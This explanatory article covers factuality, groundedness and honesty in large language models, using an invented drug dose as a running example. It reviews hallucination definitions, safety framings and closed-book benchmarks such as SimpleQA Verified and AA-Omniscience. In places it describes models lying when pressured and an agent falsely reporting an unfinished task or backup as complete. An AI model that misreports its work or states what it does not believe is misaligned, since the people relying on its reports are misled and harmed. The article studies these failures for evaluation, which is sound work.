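# Groundedness and factuality in large language models as safety concerns

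## What factuality, groundedness and honesty mean

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. They also sometimes cite sources that do not support their claims. Researchers describe these failures in terms of factuality (whether a statement is true), groundedness (whether a source supports it) and honesty (whether the model states what it treats as true). A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so anyone judging a model has to assess each one separately.

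### Training and truth

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

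In the second stage, post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the result, automatic checks often replace human ratings.

Pretraining does not test whether text is true, so a false sentence shapes the weights just as a true one does. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, notes that models absorb inaccuracies and fiction without any explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. Training on ratings helps only to the extent that raters can spot errors and care about them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also prefer answers that agree with them.

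A sentence giving someone's birthday has the same form whatever the date, so a model can learn the form without learning the date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also proved that fitting a model to the statistics of language leads to some errors even when the training text contains none.

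Many current systems add retrieval, which gives the model documents or search results to answer from. But the documents may be wrong, and the model may misreport them.

### One question, four answers

Factuality is whether a model's statement is true of the world. Groundedness is whether an identifiable source, such as a supplied document or a retrieved page, supports the statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the statement. The reader may make simple inferences. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even though it never states his age at the time.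 By design, the test does not assess the quality of P.

A model is honest when it states what it treats as true, even if it is mistaken. Nobody can look up a model's beliefs, so measuring honesty requires a way to infer them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about a fact three times in neutral wording, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards saying something else, such as drafting a press statement, and compare what it says with that belief. They count a contradiction as a lie, but not an evasive answer or a case where the neutral answers were inconsistent. The procedure leaves open whether models believe anything in the human sense.

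Now take an invented drug, tarvexol, with a true adult maximum of 40 mg a day, and ask a model for that maximum.

| What the model had | What it answered | Factual? | Grounded? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current leaflet, which lists 40 mg | 40 mg, citing the leaflet | Yes | Yes | Depends on its neutral answers |
| A page on side effects, with no dose in it | 40 mg, citing that page | Yes | No | Depends on its neutral answers |
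| An outdated leaflet, which lists 80 mg | 80 mg, citing the leaflet | No | Yes | Depends on its neutral answers |
| No document | 60 mg, the same figure it gives to every neutral question | No | No | Yes |

A pharmacist with the cited page and a reference book could fill in the factuality and groundedness columns. Filling in the honesty column requires knowing what the model says about tarvexol when nothing pushes it toward a particular answer. The 60 mg answer is honest, but the dose is 50% above the safe limit. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors of this sort "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will fix them. An answer can also be factual but dishonest, as when a model treats 60 mg as true but states 40 mg because the prompt pushes it that way.

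*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards, argued that people should demand truth from AI systems rather than honesty. A truth standard avoids having to determine what a machine believes. It also closes a loophole in honesty checks, which is that a system rewarded for convenient falsehoods may learn to treat them as true and so pass. Ren and colleagues argue for honesty instead, because tests of truth mostly reward knowledge, so a better-informed model looks more honest without being any less ready to lie. These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different people. A patient needs the stated dose to be correct, since harm comes from relying on an answer, which means accepting it or acting on it, not just saying that one trusts it. A developer deciding what to fix has to know whether the model lacked the fact or had it and stated something else.

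### Declining to answer, and degrees of confidence

A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says "I don't know", and this complicates the scoring. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60%. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Suppose a successor gets 80 right, gets 18 wrong and abstains on 2. Its accuracy is higher, at 80%, but so is its hallucination rate, at 90%. The successor makes fewer errors in total but is worse at abstaining when it lacks the answer.

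To hold back at the right moments, a model needs a usable measure of confidence. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so nine in ten answers given at 90% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the score is always the same and a user can't use it to find the wrong 40%.

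The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Opinions differ on what score is high enough. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) counts anything above 0.7 as moderate to high ability. Yona and colleagues find that published results on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, which they consider too low for a model to withhold its errors without also withholding many correct answers. Their stricter standard seems more sensible for questions about a dose of tarvexol.

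### LaMDA's separate objectives

Researchers began regularly discussing factuality and groundedness together around 2020. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) distinguished summaries that stick to the input document from summaries that are true. Two years later, Google's *LaMDA* paper (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) made groundedness a goal of its own for a family of dialog models and scored them separately on quality, safety and groundedness. Quality averaged ratings of whether a response made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Safety covered harmful suggestions and unfair bias, so a confidently wrong date would have lowered the groundedness score but not the safety score.

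They defined the groundedness metric as a fraction:

groundedness = (responses with claims about the external world that authoritative external sources can support) ÷ (all responses with claims about the external world)

A companion metric, informativeness, is the share of all responses that make supported claims about the world. If a model gives 100 responses, makes claims about the world in 50 and has support for 40, its groundedness is 80% and its informativeness 40%. Informativeness matters because groundedness excludes responses that make no such claims, like "That's a great idea", so a model could keep its groundedness high by saying very little. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that they used groundedness to quantify factuality, which conflates the two, though they acknowledged that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy.

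The evaluation prompted the model with the context of 784 dialog turns on varied topics. Three crowdworkers judged, by majority, whether each response contained factual claims and, if so, whether those claims could be verified by checking a known source. When training data was collected separately, crowdworkers skipped claims about people unknown to the public ("I baked three cakes last week"), and a claim counted as common knowledge if three crowdworkers all knew it to be true.

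*LaMDA* (2022) reports that increasing model size without further training improved quality more than safety or groundedness. Its abstract groups the latter two together, but its results section shows that groundedness did rise with size, perhaps because larger models can memorize more uncommon facts, while safety barely changed. Training on crowdworkers' annotations, together with access to a search tool, brought groundedness to 73.2%. Roughly a quarter of the finished system's responses that made claims therefore still included some without an attributable source, and the system remained well behind crowdworkers who had the same tools.

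Those results concern models long since superseded, but whether scale is enough is still an open question. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The models also differed in how their developers trained them, and Ren and colleagues attributed the honesty differences largely to design decisions. Yona and colleagues argued in May 2026 that most gains in answering factual questions without search had come from models storing more facts, and that models' awareness of what they don't know had improved much less. Factuality therefore improves to a considerable degree with capability, meaning general ability across tasks as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning and skill. There is much less reason to expect honesty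 or well-placed abstention to improve with it.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

The term "hallucination" causes a lot of confusion in this field. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces it to computer vision, where image generators produced objects that corresponded to nothing real. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) finds its first use for text in machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence.

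Summarization research adopted this older sense of hallucination, unfaithfulness to a source. Maynez and colleagues counted any part of a summary that the input document did not support, even if it was true. They called it intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document and extrinsic if it added something new. One article about a London mayoral race did not give the year of the election. A model added "2016" to its summary, which was correct but still counted as a hallucination. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, however, were wrong. In this older sense, the correct 40 mg with the useless citation is a hallucination, while the dangerous 80 mg from the outdated leaflet is not.

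Once chatbots began answering without a source document, people started using "hallucination" for false output in general. Merriam-Webster, as quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines it as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". Surveys now tend to include both senses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, separates factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the prompt or the retrieved material. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses a more unusual definition, under which even a correct statement is a hallucination if the model's training data does not support it.

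Liu and colleagues try to bring order to the varied uses of "hallucination" by asking everyone who uses the word to specify a reference world, what the model had access to in it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A hallucination is then any claim that is false under those choices. In the leaflet example, 80 mg is correct if the supplied leaflet takes precedence, but a hallucination if current medical fact does. The definition doesn't settle which choices to make, but it makes them explicit, and a claim to have "cut hallucinations by 40%" means little unless they are stated.

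In the narrow sense, a hallucination is an error stated with confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, defend this definition because a wrong answer stated flatly gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but such a wide gap between principle and practice is hard to attribute to chance. Some benchmarks have adopted the distinction. *HalluScore* (2026), for example, classes a hesitant wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination.

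A model could avoid the charge by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues concede that uniform hedging gives the user no useful information, and argue that a model's expressed doubt should match its actual uncertainty about each answer. The narrow sense is therefore safe to use only alongside a measure of how well the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Others would drop the word "hallucination" altogether. Šekrst notes that human hallucination is a matter of perception, and that no similar mental state is known to lie behind a model's false sentence. "Confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory without intent to deceive, has some support, but *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges that it too borrows from psychiatry and likens the program to a person. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, found little agreement and suggested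 substitutes including "fact fabrication", but no alternative has replaced "hallucination".

Hallucination here means a false or unsupported statement made without any sign of doubt. The condition about doubt comes from the narrow sense of the term, and "unsupported" comes from the older sense. "Unsupported" applies only where the model had a source to answer from or claimed to have one, so a correct answer from memory with no citation is ungrounded but not a hallucination. The last three tarvexol answers are all hallucinations if the model states them without doubt. "Possibly 60 mg, but I am not sure, so check the leaflet" is an error but not a hallucination, because it expresses doubt.

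## Deciding when a false answer is a safety problem

A wrong film date and a wrong dose of tarvexol can both be hallucinations, but only the wrong dose can put someone in hospital. Researchers disagree about whether such errors belong to AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing harm, or to ordinary quality control. Some treat false answers as a reliability problem, while others treat them as a safety problem because people act on what they read. A third, narrower view counts a false answer as a safety problem only when the model is uncertain and doesn't show it, not when it simply lacks the knowledge. Each view has a good argument for it, but each has trouble with some version of the tarvexol answer.

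### Falsehood as a fault of reliability

One reason to keep falsehood apart from safety is practical. Thoppilan and colleagues valued LaMDA's separate scores for safety and groundedness because they could examine the responses that did badly on one measure and develop a remedy for that problem. For safety, they trained a classifier to discard unsafe draft responses, and for groundedness, they trained the model to use a search tool. A single combined score would not have shown which remedy a model needed.

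Security research gives another reason to treat hallucination differently from an attack. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey of threats to models that handle images as well as text, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination as "mainly a reliability issue rather than a security issue involving active attackers". Attackers search for weaknesses and adapt to defenses, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use can become common once they learn to trigger it. Nobody is trying to make a model get a film's date wrong, so its average error rate is a fair guide to how often users will see such mistakes. Li and colleagues' table of threats lists what the attacker can do in each type of attack, but those columns are empty for hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also covers security and hallucination in separate chapters.

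Some experimental evidence also supports the separation. Yona and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained models to confess deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. They infer that no training can make a model report an error that it does not represent internally. If they are right, methods that reduce deliberate misconduct may do little to reduce errors caused by ignorance.

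But people can be hurt without an attacker. A patient who takes 80 mg of tarvexol suffers the same overdose whether the number came from a saboteur or an outdated leaflet. Li and colleagues describe a model that matches features of a medical scan to the wrong clinical concept and produces a convincing but false description. Their survey also lists hallucination as a safety threat, alongside attacks. Their remark about reliability therefore excludes hallucination from security, which concerns adversaries, but not from safety.

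LaMDA's separate scores for safety and groundedness overlap. The rules defining an unsafe response, listed in an appendix to the paper, cover medical and financial advice, misinformation that creates a risk of harm, and content that contradicts medical consensus. An answer that gave the wrong dose of a drug would therefore have counted against the model on both safety and groundedness. An answer that gave the correct dose might also have counted as unsafe, because the rule on medical advice applies whether or not the advice is true. Separate scores are a sensible way to organize the work of fixing a model, but they don't show that false answers are harmless.

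### Falsehood as a hazard because people act on it

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute, includes a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", which NIST defines as confidently stated but false content that may mislead or deceive users. The list also includes help with building weapons and help with cyberattacks.

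In NIST's account, a model's false statement causes harm when a user believes it, often because it sounds confident, and then acts on it or passes it on. In NIST's example, a model summarizes a patient's records incorrectly, leading a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment. Invented citations or reasoning can make users trust a false answer more, because they appear to justify it. NIST tags confabulation with the characteristics "Safe" and "Valid and Reliable", which suggests that it saw no need to choose between the two. The "Safe" tag is weak evidence of priority, though, since NIST gives it to most of the 12 risks, including environmental impacts.

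*Truthful AI* (the 2021 proposal for truth standards) adds an argument about trust. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, made false statements in most long conversations, but these rarely did much harm, partly because it was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. People trust a more accurate model more, so they become less likely to catch its remaining errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is wrong 20% of the time and one user in ten acts on its answers without checking. Out of every 100 answers, two are false and acted upon. If its successor is wrong only 5% of the time but six users in ten act without checking, the figure rises to three. Harm can therefore increase even as the error rate falls. NIST similarly warns that people may come to rely too heavily on generative AI as it grows more reliable.

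The proposal also points to a gap in accountability. Laws against lying and fraud often depend on intent to deceive, and companies lie less than they might because employees can face personal liability. A court can't punish a model the way it punishes an employee, and one model can talk to millions of people at once.

Reliance alone is too broad a test for whether a false answer is a safety problem, because people act on nearly everything they read, even if they only repeat it. Every error would then be a safety problem, and the label would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. *Truthful AI* objects only to "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. Whoever judges a statement has to consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and what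 standard of evidence suits the field. They ignore why the system made the statement. A claim that is more likely true than false can still fail the test if the system expressed far more confidence than the evidence allowed.

This standard is more useful for assigning blame than for finding danger. A model that has the current tarvexol leaflet and still answers 80 mg is clearly negligent. If it had only the outdated leaflet, it would probably not count as negligent under the proposal, because the source was at fault, but the patient would still swallow 80 mg. Meanwhile, a model that carelessly misdates a film is negligent, although nobody is worse off. The proposal partly addresses this by letting standards vary between fields, so that users could demand more of a system that gives legal information than of one that recommends television programs. The obvious reason for demanding more is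 that legal mistakes do more harm, so severity has to enter the judgment somewhere.

### Hidden doubt as the hazard

Yona and colleagues locate the danger in how a model presents its answer. As models produce more sophisticated work, users find it harder to check and depend more on the model to indicate which parts need checking. The paper therefore calls honest communication of uncertainty "a safety requirement". It compares a model to a doctor. Patients don't expect a good doctor to know everything, but they trust one who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. The paper also links expressing doubt to human oversight, because it invites users to verify the answer or look for other sources.

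Another advantage of this argument is that its standard looks achievable. A model can't know every fact, but it can in principle match its wording to its internal confidence, because it already contains everything it needs to do so. It is fair to expect developers to deliver this, whereas every model ever built would fail a standard of complete accuracy.

The strict position, that honest ignorance is never a safety fault, extends the reasoning of Yona and colleagues, who do not say that all other errors fall outside safety. It has some appeal because it reserves the word "safety" for conduct and leaves gaps in a model's general knowledge to the people who make models more capable, so that a safety team does not spend its time on them.

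However, sincere errors can kill. The model described earlier answers every neutral question about tarvexol with 60 mg, when the safe maximum is 40 mg. Yona and colleagues define a model as confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. By that definition, this model is fully confident, so its answer conceals no uncertainty. A cautious patient who asks twice will get the same wrong dose twice and feel reassured. The strict position implies that the resulting overdose was not a safety matter, which is hard to defend.

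A false answer can still be a safety problem when it expresses doubt. A patient who is told "possibly 60 mg" while in pain at two in the morning may take 60 mg anyway. Expressing doubt makes it more likely that someone will check the answer, but does not guarantee it.

### How official documents and companies classify factual error

Surveys of AI risks tend to cover factual error, but documents that set conditions for releasing a model tend to leave it out.

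*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers two topics under malfunctions, "reliability challenges" and loss of control. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists fabricated information among the reliability failures. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the previous edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, but they kept reliability. They make no policy recommendations, so including reliability does not commit any government to act.

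The press release for the same publication, which AAP reproduces in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that hallucinations "have become less common". This is good news, but people may also now check answers less.

NIST also puts confabulation among malfunctions in a suggested grouping of its 12 risks. It based that grouping partly on the interim edition of the international report, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

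The safety and security chapter of the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models specifies four systemic risks for developers of the most advanced models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Factual error is not among them, but a separate list of model traits that may give rise to systemic risk includes a tendency to "hallucinate". A developer who follows the code therefore has to consider hallucination as a possible cause of some larger harm, but need not treat it as a harm in itself.

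In frontier safety frameworks, AI companies describe how they will manage severe risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The 2025 versions from three leading developers set no threshold for factual error. OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Anthropic's centered on weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's covered those dangers along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that might undermine human control.

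OpenAI's criteria help explain why its 2025 framework left out factual error. The framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A wrong dose harms one patient at a time, so it falls far below that threshold unless the same error reaches a great many patients. Because the framework was meant to identify catastrophic risks, leaving out factual error is not evidence that such error is harmless.

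OpenAI's other safety documents do cover hallucination. The GPT-5 system card (August 2025), which described the company's tests of that model, reported hallucination rates in the same chapter as deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). When OpenAI opened a public page of safety evaluations in May 2025, hallucination was one of its four headings. The company therefore measured factual error as a safety issue, but its framework did not make release depend on the results.

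### A test with four factors

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Applied to a false answer, this definition breaks down into parts. For lasting harm to occur, someone has to rely on the answer, nobody must notice the error in time, and the damage must be of a kind that people can't fully repair. As a formula:

expected lasting harm per false answer = S × R × (1 − N) × (1 − U)

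S is the severity of the harm if someone acts on the answer. R is the chance that the user relies on it. N is the chance that someone notices the error before it causes harm, and U is the share of the harm that people can undo. Multiplying the result by the number of false answers gives the total expected harm for a given use.

The formula is crude, but it shows why to start with severity. R, N and U all lie between 0 and 1, while severity ranges from a moment's embarrassment to death, so severity usually has the largest effect on the result. Halving the chance of reliance only halves the harm, but a check that catches 99 errors in 100 divides it by a hundred. A very good check can therefore make up for high severity where a mediocre one can't.

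This suggests a rule that requires no numerical estimates. It starts with the worst outcome that a competent person in the field would take seriously. If that outcome is minor and easy to undo, the false answer is a quality fault, unless the same error reaches a huge number of people. If the outcome is grave or permanent, the false answer is a safety problem, unless someone can give a specific reason why users will not rely on it or name a specific check that will catch it. A disclaimer telling users to verify important information does not count as such a check, because it catches no errors by itself.

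The factors also affect one another. A confident tone or an invented citation makes users more likely to rely on an answer and less likely to question it. A real citation can instead help users check the answer, which is why Thoppilan and colleagues wanted LaMDA's responses to rest on known sources. Expressing doubt where it is warranted also makes users more likely to check, and the tarvexol example does not undermine this part of Yona and colleagues' argument. The test should include honesty because it helps people notice errors, but honesty does not excuse the errors they miss.

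*Truthful AI* raises an objection to any standard of this kind. To judge whether a statement caused damage, an investigator has to trace events well beyond the statement, which is difficult and expensive. The investigator may also miss people who suffered indirect harm or never learned that the statement had deceived them. This is a strong argument against using harm to decide penalties after the fact. It is weaker when a developer or customer is deciding what to fix before release, because rough estimates are often enough for that, though not always. NIST acknowledges that the downstream scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate.

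The test applies to a particular use, so the same sentence can pass in one use and fail in another. Developers of general-purpose models therefore find it hard to apply, since they don't know who will ask what. Thoppilan and colleagues suggested that different applications might need different levels of safety and groundedness, depending on the risks and benefits of each. Developers can still apply the test to the serious uses they can foresee, such as people asking a chatbot about medicines.

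### A trivia answer, a drug dose and an agent's report

The table below applies the formula to five situations. All the figures are invented, on a scale where 1 is a brief embarrassment and 10,000 is a life-threatening injury. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for instance by editing files or running programs.

| False answer | Severity | Chance of reliance | Chance someone notices in time | Share people can undo | Expected lasting harm |
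|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong release year for a film | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 80 mg of tarvexol, to a patient at home | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2,250 |
| 80 mg of tarvexol, in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each order | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 25 |
| An agent reports a finished spreadsheet that it has not finished | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| An agent reports a finished backup that it has not made, and the user erases the original | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 810 |

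The wrong film date is a quality fault, even though almost everyone who asks will believe it, because its severity is so low that the other factors hardly matter. A question about an election date may also look like trivia, but a voter who learns the right date a day late has no remedy. If many people use the same model, they may all get the same wrong date. NIST notes a related danger in lending and hiring, where reliance on one model exposes many decisions to the same failure.

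The dose is a safety problem for the patient at home, and would still be one if the severity estimate were ten times too high. In the hospital, the pharmacist's check reduces the expected harm 90-fold. That is a good reason to treat the hospital differently, but the protection lasts only as long as the pharmacist stays alert. If years of correct answers make the pharmacist check less carefully and the catch rate falls from 99% to 90%, the expected harm rises tenfold. The source of the 80 mg figure doesn't affect these results, so an answer grounded in an outdated leaflet gets the same score as a sincere error from memory if both lead to the same overdose.

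The agent's false report can't be classified just one way, since the two examples differ by a factor of 9,000. A user who opens the spreadsheet will see at once that it is incomplete, but nobody looks at a backup until they need it, and by then the original is gone. People are more likely to rely on what an agent reports, because they delegate a task to avoid doing it themselves, and checking thoroughly can take nearly as long as doing the work. In some systems, another program acts on the report before any person reads it. But a task often leaves evidence. A simple script can confirm that a backup file exists and opens correctly, which is easier than confirming a dose mentioned in conversation.

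In the agent's case, the formula measures the harm from one false answer but ignores what the answer reveals about the model. Suppose the agent reports that the spreadsheet task succeeded when its own log shows that it failed. It may have misread the log. But if it says, when asked neutrally, that the task is unfinished, then its earlier report contradicted what it treats as true, and it might also misreport a backup this way. Whoever is responsible for the agent should then score the behavior's severity by the most serious task they plan to give it, rather than by the spreadsheet task.

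## Measuring what a model knows and whether it admits ignorance

The total harm from false answers depends on how many a model gives and how bad each one is. The simplest way to count them is with a closed-book test, in which the model answers short factual questions without documents or search and a grader compares its answers with a key. Removing search isolates what the model has stored in its weights and shows what it does when the answer isn't there.

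TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions about popular misconceptions, was an early standard test. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the tests that modern models have saturated, meaning their scores are too high to tell the best models apart. Two harder tests, SimpleQA (since cleaned up as SimpleQA Verified) and AA-Omniscience, have largely replaced it.

### Choosing the questions

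In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions written by paid trainers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports how the questions were chosen. Each had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A second trainer answered each question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two trainers agreed. At least one of four answers from OpenAI's models also had to be wrong. A third trainer later answered 1,000 of the questions, and about 3% proved faulty, mostly because they were ambiguous or because reputable sources disagreed.

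Haas and colleagues also found that SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and that almost a third of all its answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates looked bad at facts in general. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, and questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers. They then balanced the topics and corrected or discarded answers on which sources conflicted. They kept the 1,000 hardest of the remaining 1,073 questions.

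AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a program running GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The program also revised vague questions, changing "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Automation makes the test easy to update, but the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models, and all the questions are in English.

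Both tests favor questions that leading models get wrong, so a model's failure rate on them, such as 45% on SimpleQA Verified, does not estimate how often it errs in ordinary use. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts closer to ordinary use, with questions that many users care about, but its developers kept only the challenging ones.

### Grading an answer

Jackson and colleagues instruct the model to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, since admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure is an abstention, graded as not attempted.

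SimpleQA Verified has no grade for partial answers. Instead, Haas and colleagues set an acceptable range for each numerical answer. For example, 8,282 UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the grader accepts any answer from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding these ranges raised the main score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost two points, although the model's answers had not changed. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little if different people graded them.

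Hedged answers are harder to grade. Under the SimpleQA Verified rules, a response that lists several candidates without choosing one is an abstention, but a response that leans toward a wrong answer is incorrect, however much doubt it expresses. If 60 mg is wrong, "Possibly 60 mg, but I am not sure, so check the leaflet" would get the same grade as "60 mg". The test therefore counts hedged wrong answers as errors along with hallucinations. This probably matters less in AA-Omniscience, because a model that follows the instruction to give just the answer has little room to hedge.

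### Combining the grades

SimpleQA's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

The table below shows results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025, as percentages of all questions. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

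| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | −41.3 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. Under the formula, one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so for these two models a 15% chance would be enough.

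Wei and colleagues acknowledged this loophole and described a score without it. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p points. If a model's chance of being right is q, guessing earns q − p(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is greater than p ÷ (1 + p). That threshold is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9.

AA-Omniscience sets the penalty at 1. Its two distinctive measures are:

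net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate's denominator includes partially correct answers, which makes the rate slightly lower than one based only on wrong answers and abstentions. The share of all questions that a model got wrong equals its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get fully right.

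### Reading the published figures

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest so far, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and 37 wrong (86% of the remaining 43), and it abstained or was partly right on the other 6. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives a net score of 20, which matches the leaderboard at the time, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher, at 26, with a hallucination rate of 36%. Those two figures imply that it got about 46 in 100 right and 20 wrong, so it answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but made far fewer errors.

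The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate a hallucination rate from a model's accuracy and net score. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference means that it answered 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it did not answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) This rate describes only the fifth of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it is less alarming than it sounds for the best model on the list.

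Journalists often misread the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 4.2% of the questions that it did not answer correctly, but the summary of *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) states that it "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models with at least 45% of answers correct. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of the whole test (4.2% of the remaining 55%). The misreading makes Carbon look worse than it was and hides the many questions it may have left unanswered. The same mistake would turn GPT-5.5's 37 wrong answers in 100 into 86. Voss also makes it with a version of Grok, writing that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions when 22% was its hallucination rate.

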